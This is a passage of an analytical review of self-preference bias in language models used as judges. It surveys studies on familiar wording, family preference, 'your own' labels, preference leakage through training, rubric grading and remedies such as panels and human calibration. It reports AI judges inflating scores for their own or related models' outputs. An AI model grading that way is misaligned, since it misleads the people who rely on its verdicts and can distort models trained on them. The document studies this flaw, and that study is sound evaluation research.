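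As described earlier, a judge can also seem biased on this score just by guessing. Chen, Wang and colleagues report a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 points for the 14B version, and conclude that larger models favour themselves less. Both models compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. If the outside models preferred the 0.5B model's answer in 8% of pairs, the 0.5B model would get a score of 42 just by guessing.

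To test the effect of wording, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They then left DeepSeek out of the gold judgments. These are four of the results:

| Judge | New style | Bias before (points) | Bias after (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
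| Qwen2.5 72B, assistant version | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant version | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The bias fell in every case, as expected if judges favour their own wording. The researchers checked that the rewritten answers kept roughly the same meaning, but a strong model that rewrites a clumsy answer probably improves it too. If the small model's answers got better, the outside verdict would move towards one half, and the bias score of a small judge that mostly guesses would fall even if its behaviour didn't change. This problem affects the two large judges less, but their bias fell by only 1.9 and 0.8 points.

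Mahbub and Feng replaced only two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms, a much smaller change that was less likely to alter quality. The effect was also small. In four additional judges, accuracy on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong rose by 3 to 7 points, and three of those judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

When the judge paraphrased its rival's explanation, self-preference rose instead, which Mahbub and Feng attributed to agreement. To compare the effects of style and agreement, they swapped the explanations, attaching the judge's to the rival's correct answer and the rival's to the judge's wrong answer. The three stronger judges then chose the correct answer more often, even though they had originally rejected it. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that the judges preferred their own style. However, a stronger model probably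 writes more convincing explanations, so the judges may have been responding to quality.

Their experiment with computer code gives clearer evidence that wording can affect a judge's choice even when the judge doesn't recognise its own work. They had another model restyle a judge's faulty programs without changing their output. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5, restyling raised its accuracy from 23% to 55%, while the share of programs it recognised as its own stayed at about 14%. Its accuracy also rose in comparisons with Llama 3.2 1B, although it recognised none of its own programs in those pairs before or after restyling. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 22 cases against GPT-3.5 and far fewer against Llama 3.2 1B, so the experiment needs repeating with more programs.

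### Models that learned from the judge

Researchers can test the effect of shared training directly by training other models on a judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each "teacher" model's answers. The teachers then judged the students' answers to 1,305 new questions.

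Say that GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in a share a of the comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in a share b. If both judges have the same taste, a equals b, however good each student is. When there are no ties, the researchers' leakage score works out as

score = (a − b) / (4m(1 − m))

where m is the average of a and b. When the students are evenly matched, m is 0.5 and the score is just the gap between the judges. Shares of 62% and 38% give a score of 24%. When one student is much better, the same gap produces a higher score. Shares of 85% and 75% are only 10 points apart but give a score of 16%.

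The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9% respectively. But for GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), so teachers don't always favour their own students more than another teacher does.

Gemini was involved in every large score, but the formula can't show which of the two judges caused the gap. If GPT-4o were neutral and Gemini strongly favoured its own student, the score would be the same as if each judge moderately favoured its own. The score leaves out the third judge's verdicts on the same students, which could help to separate these possibilities.

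Li and colleagues then changed how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is a student of the judge, and answers the same prompts again | 19.3% |
| The writer is a student of the judge, and answers new prompts | 22.3% |
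| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after it passed through one student to another. It was weaker for judges that only belonged to the same family, and weakest for the older judges. We would expect this order from shared training, although the older judges were also less capable. GPT-3.5 also has a strong position bias, which shrinks the gap.

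The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' text. When asked to identify it, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. A small program trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. The text therefore contained traces of the teacher, which may have affected the judges' preferences even though the judges couldn't use them to identify the author.

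The score also depended on how the student learned from the teacher. It was 23.6% when the student was trained to copy the teacher's answers, 5.2% when it was trained on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when it saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt but had no further training. Copying answers passes on wording and layout as well as taste, while learning from choices mainly passes on taste, so these results suggest that much of the preference depends on how the text is written.

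The researchers checked this by having a separate model rewrite the students' answers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered the score less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Familiar writing therefore seems to account for part of the preference, but more than half of it remained in every case.

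### Models from the same family

Judges also prefer answers from models in their own family, but this preference is easy to confuse with answer quality. *Who Judges Matters* had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers to 194 prompts, for 9,312 judgments in all. When preference was measured as how much more a judge supported its own family than the others, Qwen favoured its family by 16.0 points and Yi didn't favour its family at all. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and across the four families this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with quality.

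The researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same answers. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

Judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time when the order of a pair was swapped. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which removed any preference the judges had on them from the results. On pairs where the judge was consistent, the average difference was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. The 21.1 figure isn't a corrected estimate, because the consistent pairs come disproportionately from Qwen and may be unusual in other ways.

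The family preference was closely connected with familiar wording. The average log probability per word or word fragment was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4, as in the two examples above. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on a log-odds scale. This means the same-family advantage fell from about 35% better odds to about 12% better odds.

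The researchers point out that the 61% does not measure how much of the preference familiarity causes. Shared training could independently make a text easier for the judge to predict and more likely to be preferred by the judge. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict the judges' choices. An experiment that makes a text more or less predictable to the judge without changing its quality is still needed to test whether familiarity causes the preference.

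*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found an even larger family effect in its medical rankings, where judges placed their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. According to the study, this figure can't separate a preference for the family from a preference for the judge's own answer because it averages the two. However, combining it with the study's other main figure allows a rough separation.

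On average, judges ranked their own and their sibling's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, but those seven include the sibling, which also favoured the answer. If o is a judge's lift for its own answer and s its lift for its sibling's, both measured against judges from other families, then (o + s)/2 = 1.27 and o − s/7 = 1.22, which gives about 1.39 for o and 1.16 for s. If both figures give every judge equal weight, judges favoured their sibling's answer almost as much as their own, and most of what looked like self-preference was a preference for the family.

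The criteria in the prompt didn't cause the bias. When the judges ranked answers on overall quality without any stated criteria, the average self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as with the criteria.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own families. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no family effect beyond chance in three generators.

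If different training makes judges disagree about each other's text, giving two models the same training should make them disagree less. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's bias score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points, and Qwen's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. The developers' own assistant versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. These results fit the prediction, but the training also taught the base models to follow a judge's instructions, and better judging lowers the score too.

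### Labels that say "your own"

Familiar wording and shared training affect judgments through the text, so changing only the author's name tests neither. To study the name alone, Chae and colleagues chose a task in which wording couldn't reveal the author. They gave ten models from 2025 and 2026 the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model had to pick the 20 most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. Nobody wrote the stories, and the judges saw only the selected sentences.

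The choices still differed from model to model. A simple program could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the blind experiment, each model rated all 300 selections three times, for a total of 9,000 ratings. The models scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling.

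Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated their own selections significantly higher than others', while Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models rated theirs significantly lower. After the researchers adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each model's selections did overall, the ten judges together still rated their own selections 0.18 points higher. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the difference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

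Two judges were left out because, on every criterion, each gave at least 81% of its ratings to just two neighbouring scores. A judge that rates everything alike will rate weak selections too generously. If it is a weak selector, that includes its own selections, and the generosity shows up in the statistical model as self-preference.

The researchers also ran a version that kept all ten judges and let each have its own premium. The average was again 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44, so the true average could be zero or fairly large. The judges' premiums had a standard deviation of about 0.41. The blind experiment therefore found no reliable average preference, but it doesn't show that every judge was neutral.

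Chae and colleagues treat this result as evidence against familiarity, because each model should find its own pattern of choices familiar. I think it fits the familiarity explanation about as well. Perplexity depends mostly on wording, and here the wording was equally unfamiliar to all the judges. If self-preference comes from familiar wording, it should disappear when no model is judging its own wording.

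For the second experiment, the researchers paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models that the same judge had rated almost equally when blind. There were 40 pairs per judge. They showed every selection under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", without naming any model. These are the average scores:

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
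|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points, and the true author made almost no difference. The shift was smallest for coherence (0.29) and largest for how much the elements depended on one another (0.57). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

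This is strong evidence that a label can change a verdict, but the two labels differ in more than ownership. Only one contains the words "language model", and a judge may mark down anything attributed to a machine, as some human readers do. A label such as "a colleague's selection" would help to separate this effect from the judge favouring its own work.

The effect was smaller on more realistic material. Chae and colleagues had the ten models write 90 research proposals and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to make their style more uniform. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, which was about a third of the effect in the story experiment relative to the length of each scale. It raised the scores for novelty and excitement by similar amounts and lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

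*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports an even smaller shift. Models rated the same answer 0.10 points more reliable, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the label credited it to them instead of another source. Compared with the rating for an anonymous answer, their own label raised the rating by about 0.06 and the other label lowered it by about 0.05. The models corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the task was too easy to show whether the labels affect correction.

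### Labels that name a model

When a text carries a label such as "Claude" or "Gemini", a judge may respond to that model's reputation as well as to whether the text is its own. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write blog posts on ten topics. All three models then picked the best post on each topic, with no labels, true labels or one of two sets of false labels.

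Without author labels, each judge picked its own post 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. True labels raised Claude's rate to 60% but lowered Gemini's from 45% to 11%. If judges simply preferred posts labelled as their own, Gemini's rate would have risen. When the same Gemini posts were labelled as Claude's, Gemini picked them 51% of the time.

Claude's choices also seem to depend on reputation. It picked its own posts 60% of the time when they were labeled Claude, 54% when they were labeled ChatGPT and only 18% when they were labeled Gemini. The labels on the competing posts changed at the same time, so they may explain part of each shift. The experiment also had only 30 posts. Scores for individual qualities changed far less than the picks did, by at most 12 percentage points.

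Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested the same idea with newer models and much weaker labels. Popov gave four unpublished documents written without AI filenames such as "Document_from_Claude". Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon then rated the writing from 0 to 10, producing 10,944 ratings in all. Using the name of the judge's own family instead of a rival's changed the average score by only −0.10 for Sonnet, −0.04 for Sol and +0.05 for Argon.

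Scores for individual documents shifted much more than the averages. The name Claude lowered Sonnet's score by 0.56 for a book chapter and 0.49 for an article on chess, but raised it by 0.75 for an exam answer. With only four documents, a different selection could have produced a clear preference for or against Sonnet's own name. Repeating each rating 152 times makes the figures precise for these documents but provides little evidence about others. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by models, Popov did find some preference for the judge's own model family, though the effect of a label still varied with the text.

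A filename is also ambiguous. "From Claude" could mean that a model wrote the document, that it edited the document or that a person called Claude sent it. The judge must also recognize the name as its own, which some models don't. The phrase "your own selection" avoids both problems, which may be one reason Chae and colleagues found a consistent effect and Popov did not.

The effect of an author label can depend on how the judge receives the document. When Popov sent Sonnet the exam answer and its filename together in a prompt, the name Claude raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet received the same text through Anthropic's software, the name made almost no difference (5.57 without it and 5.58 with it). When Sonnet opened the document as an uploaded file, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

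## What this means for using models as judges

A judge's extra preference for its own text changes a ranking only when the ranking includes that judge or a closely related model, but a preference that all judges share changes every ranking. Most remedies reduce only a judge's extra preference for its own text.

### A panel of five judges

Suppose five models answer the same questions, and the same five models then judge every answer against a human one. In the additive model, judge j picks model i's answer in a share m + a_i + b_j of the comparisons, plus the premium g if i and j are the same model. Averaged over all five judges, model i scores

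m + a_i + b̄ + g/5

where b̄ is the judges' average liking for model text. Averaging divides the premium by five, and leaving out each model's verdicts on its own answers removes it. Neither step changes a_i, because every judge adds the same a_i.

For example, let all judges like model text equally, and let the premium be 0.10. On quality alone, the answers of models A, B and C would beat the human answers in 70%, 64% and 60% of comparisons. C also writes in a style that every judge likes, which adds 12 points. (Models D and E score lower throughout.)

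| Who judges | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quality alone) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 | A, B, C |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | B, C, A |
| All five models | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 | C, A, B |
| All five, without verdicts on their own answers | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.72 | C, A, B |

When B is the only judge, it ranks its own answers first. The panel ranks B below A, but it still ranks C first, even though C's answers are the weakest of the three. A panel of fifty judges with the same taste would also rank C first.

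In the AI–AI bias data, Żatuchin estimated a premium of 1.9 percentage points. Averaging five judges' verdicts would reduce it to about 0.4 points, but the gap of 18 to 26 points between the most and least appealing generators would remain.

If every model in the ranking is also a judge and all favor their own answers by the same amount, averaging the judges' rankings gives each model the same bonus and the order doesn't change. If they favor their own answers by different amounts, the order can change, as it did in the medical rankings from *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did, and Claude Sonnet 5 placed its own 0.65 places higher. Averaged over eight judges, this gave Sol a bonus of 0.37 places and Sonnet one of 0.08, which put Sol ahead of Sonnet in the overall ranking.

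When judges differ in generosity, leaving out each model's verdicts on its own text puts the generous models at a disadvantage, because the judges that remain are stricter on average. With five judges, a model that is 0.08 more generous than the average loses 0.02 from its own score. Subtracting each judge's average score before combining the scores largely fixes this, and so does using ranks.

A strict judge can prefer its own answers and still give them lower scores than other judges do. Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A leaderboard on which every model scored its own answers would penalise Terra for being strict.

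### When a shared preference does no harm

If every judge ranks a model highly because its answers are more accurate, a_i is what the ranking should measure. It does harm when it comes from something readers don't need, such as extra length or a confident tone. We can't tell these cases apart from the verdicts, because every judge in the example would give the same verdicts whether C's extra 12 points came from better answers or from style.

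Agreement among judges doesn't show that their verdict is right, since they can share mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at test items that every model had failed, so any "passed" verdict was a mistake. Five judges from different families still agreed more than chance would predict about which failures to wrongly pass. Their Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.31 for simple instructions and 0.15 for code. The figure for instructions is based on only 60 cases, compared with 1,850 for code.

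Only evidence from outside the judges can show whether a_i reflects quality or style. That evidence can come from a program that checks the answers or from people who resemble the intended readers. The choice of people matters because trained writers and general readers disagreed about which literary passages were better.

### Grading by checklist

In rubric-based grading, a judge decides whether a reply meets each of a set of specific criteria, such as containing no commas, instead of comparing two replies or choosing a score. Pombal and colleagues tested 12 judges on two sets of criteria that a program can check: the instructions in 541 prompts, and 5,685 hidden tests for 177 programming problems.

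Their ratio, as in the recognition test, divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so. On code, some were much larger. These are the results for the largest judge from each of five families, and for a majority vote of all five:

| Judge | Correct verdicts on code | Ratio for its own code | Ratio for the same code when all five vote |
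|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' failing programs. A judge that passes one in 200 of those and one in ten of its own failures has a ratio of 20 while making few mistakes overall. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, the researchers grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but zero in the easiest. GPT-5 may also have misread some problems the same way when writing the code and when grading it.

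The vote greatly lowered GPT-5's ratio, but the panel still wrongly passed GPT-5's code about four times as often as code by unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one vote, so at least two other judges had to pass the code each time. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from mistakes that several judges made about the same code.

The researchers used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria written by people, to study criteria that no program can check. They took the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher than the reference did, on a scale of 100, after the researchers adjusted for how strictly it grades in general. Its reference score was 8 points above the next model's, so the extra points would not have changed which model came first.

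Gemma 3 4B distorted the ranking much more. Adding its deviations to the reference scores moves it from tenth place to fifth, almost level with GPT-5, which falls from first to fourth. The two larger Gemma models both end up above GPT-5. Few people would choose such a small model as a judge, since it agreed with the reference on only 71% of criteria. But weak judgment alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the two Llama models, which had the lowest reference scores, gained less than 2 points each.

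The judges overrated themselves more on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. The reference is a vote of models, so it can't reveal a taste that most models share. One proposed remedy, dropping the criteria on which judges disagree, has the same problem. It lowered self-preference in the test with simple instructions, but it keeps the criteria on which judges make the same mistake.

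### Medical answers and image descriptions

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the premium depended far more on the judge than on the medical topic. The average premium ranged from 0.91 places for radiology questions to 1.54 for family medicine, while individual judges' premiums ranged from 0.32 to 2.94. The two GPT judges' large premiums are a concern because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks, according to a review the paper cites.

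When the models talked to simulated patients instead of answering single questions, the premium was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. The shared preference for length was much stronger. A conversation with twice as much text ranked 1.7 to 3.0 places higher, depending on how many turns the judges saw. This is not necessarily a bias, because a longer conversation may reflect a more careful doctor. The physicians' review could show whether it is one once the review is finished.

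Models that judge image descriptions also favour their own. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human captions for comparison and once without, which produced 1,296,000 scores.

The researchers standardised each judge's average scores to make strict and generous judges comparable. They then standardised the 12 scores that each generator received. For a model's own captions, the result shows how many standard deviations higher the model scored them than the other judges did.

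All 12 models favoured their own captions by this measure. The highest score was 3.02, for InternVL2.5-8B. With 12 judges the measure can't go above about 3.3, so this model's rating of its own captions was a clear outlier. But if the other 11 judges agreed closely enough, a difference of one point out of 100 would produce the same score. The scores therefore don't show how many places the premium would move any model in a ranking.

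### Estimating a judge's bias from independent scores

An auditor who has independent scores for the same texts can estimate a judge's bias directly. *Play Favorites* does this with a regression. For judge j and a text with human score S, it assumes

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j[own text] + λ[same family] + η_d + error

The term δ_j describes how generous the judge is, and β_j describes how closely it follows the human scores. The term η_d allows for differences between criteria, such as helpfulness and conciseness. The term γ_j is the amount the judge adds to the score for its own text, and λ is the amount it adds for text by other models in its family.

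In the paper's simulated example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. For two texts with a human score of 0.5, the judge gives another model's text 0.40 and its own 0.65. If the judge's own texts are worse on average, its average scores for its own and other models' texts may look equal, which hides this bias. If its own texts are better on average, comparing the average scores exaggerates the bias.

The researchers applied the method to nine models, which answered 596 prompts and then judged their own and one another's answers. Three trained people scored each answer on every criterion that applied. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00, but they were about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

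Noise in the human scores can produce a bias of this size. If the human scores have reliability r (1 means no noise) and the judge's own texts are better than the others by D, the regression estimates

γ + β(1 − r)·D

instead of γ. The raters' average agreement was 0.28, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.5 for the average of three raters. With β = 0.8 and D = 0.05, an unbiased judge would then seem to have a bias of 0.02. This would make strong writers look biased towards themselves and weak writers look modest, much like the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. It fits the older GPT-3.5 Turbo less well. The agreement figure may also understate the raters' reliability, since all three gave the same score 81% of the time.

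The method also assumes that people and judges share every other preference. If all model judges like GPT-4o's style more than people do, GPT-4o's estimated self-bias includes that shared preference. As a check, the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from judges in another family, whose own answers they left out, and got similar estimates. Running the audit with human scores and again with model scores is useful because it measures how far a judge departs from people and from other models. A large difference between the two results would point to a preference that models share.

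*Play Favorites* suggests subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's later scores. This should work for texts like those in the audit. But the bias varied between criteria and was mostly larger for open questions than for summaries, so a correction estimated on summaries may be wrong for chatbot answers.

### When verdicts become training signals

A judge's bias misleads people who read a leaderboard based on its verdicts, and it also changes the next model when those verdicts are used in training. In a common setup, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one.

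Judges usually compare answers that all come from one model, so the own-model premium adds the same amount to each answer and can't change which one wins. The harm in this case comes from biases that favour some of the model's answers over others. For example, a judge that scores familiar wording higher will reward the model's most typical answers. The own-model premium does matter when developers use a judge to pick training examples from several models' answers, because the judge then picks too many of its own.

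A toy calculation shows how this can get worse over time. A judge scores each answer as q + 0.5s, where q is quality and s is a style that readers don't care about. The two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge picks the best of 16 answers. On average, the winner is 1.6 points above the mean in quality and 0.8 in style, so training on the winners mostly improves quality.

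Now suppose training has made the answers almost equally good, so the standard deviation of quality is only 0.25. The winner is then 0.2 points above the mean in quality but 1.6 points above it in style. The judge is the same as before, but training with its verdicts now mainly changes the style.

Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make training stall and degrade sooner, though they did not test this. They cite *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), which found that models amplify their bias towards themselves when they revise their answers using their own feedback. However, according to *Play Favorites*, that result relies on the assumption that people and models use the rating scale the same way, which isn't always true.

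In Li and colleagues' experiment, student models picked up little of their teacher's preference from one round of training on its choices, but many rounds could have a larger effect. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model with different judges and having people rate the answers after each round. If the judge's scores kept rising while the human ratings stalled, the model would be learning the judge's preferences.

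### Whether the strongest model is the best judge

Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more capable models are not reliably fairer judges. They use the term "Machiavellian judges" for models that can tell good answers from bad ones but still favour their own.

Pombal and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. They formed all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges and used the members' accuracy to predict their average self-preference ratio. The coefficient is positive, so the members' average ratio was higher in panels with more accurate members, although the paper presents the result as evidence that accurate judges make panels fairer. Accurate judges can still be a good choice. GPT-5 gave the right verdict on code 97% of the time, and its leniency towards its own family does no harm if no GPT model is in the ranking.

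Accuracy on code also doesn't guarantee good judgment on questions that no program can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart and about which the researchers felt strongly confident.

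The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of pairs, while other researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests. Self-preference can't explain these low scores, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It does show a gap between the best model and the researchers, which Baig and colleagues think future models could close. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models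 give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

### What each remedy removes

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Showing both orders | The advantage of a slot | Every preference about the text |
| Hiding who wrote the text | The effect of names and labels | Preferences that come from the text itself |
| Using judges from other families | The own-model premium and most family preference | Shared taste, and the new judge's own leanings |
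| Using a panel | Most of the premium, and tastes peculiar to one judge | Shared taste |
| Rewriting all texts in one style | Part of the preference for certain wording | Preferences about content |
| Checking answers with a program | All of these preferences | Anything the program doesn't check |
| Calibrating against people | Tastes that models have and people don't | People's own biases, and noise |

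Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of judgments and probably won't reduce self-preference. In the medical experiment, correcting for the position of each answer left the average premium at 1.22 places. Avoiding pairwise comparisons may help more, since Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges used checklists or scored one answer at a time.

Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort, and it prevents the large shifts that the label "your own" caused in story ratings. But in the medical rankings, the premium was slightly larger when names were hidden.

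A judge from another family removes the premium only if it is unrelated to the models in the ranking. Models from different developers can still be related if one has learned from the other's output. Koyama and colleagues found that some image models also favoured related models, and suspect shared components and training data are the cause. An outside judge can also favour one developer's models, as GPT-6 Luna did with Anthropic's.

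Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of any single judge's quirks. Koyama and colleagues report that a weighted combination of judges showed less preference for particular models while still agreeing with human ratings. But adding judges soon stops helping much if they make the same mistakes. If judges' errors correlate at ρ, averaging k judges leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of one judge's error variance. With ρ at 0.3, close to the agreement on failed instructions, averaging five judges leaves 44% of that variance and averaging a hundred leaves 31%.

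Rewriting every answer in one style is the only remedy in the table that addresses shared taste without human ratings or a program that checks answers. The rewriting model may also repair weak answers, so this remedy is better for testing a ranking than for producing one. If a model falls several places after the rewrite, its style had probably raised its rank.

Checkable answers remove these preferences only if a program checks them. When a model decides whether an answer meets an objective criterion, self-preference can persist, as it did in the code tests.

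Human calibration uses a few human judgments to correct many by a model. Suppose the judge prefers model C's answers to human-written ones in 72% of 5,000 comparisons. People then judge a sample of these comparisons and prefer C's answers in 60% of them, while the judge prefers C's in 72% of the same sample. Subtracting this 12-point gap from the judge's overall score gives a corrected score of 60%. Doing this separately for each model removes both the judge's bias toward its own text and the bias toward C's style that AI judges share.

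This calibration is difficult because it takes many human judgments. If people and the judge disagree on a quarter of comparisons, separating B from C, which are 4 points apart, takes about 1,250 human judgments per model. Yang and colleagues estimated that people would charge $5,000 to $7,500 to score their 2,000 answers, which two models scored for $77.81. At the human price, the calibration would cost roughly $3,100 to $4,700 per model. Doubling the gap between models would cut the number of judgments, and therefore the cost, to a quarter.
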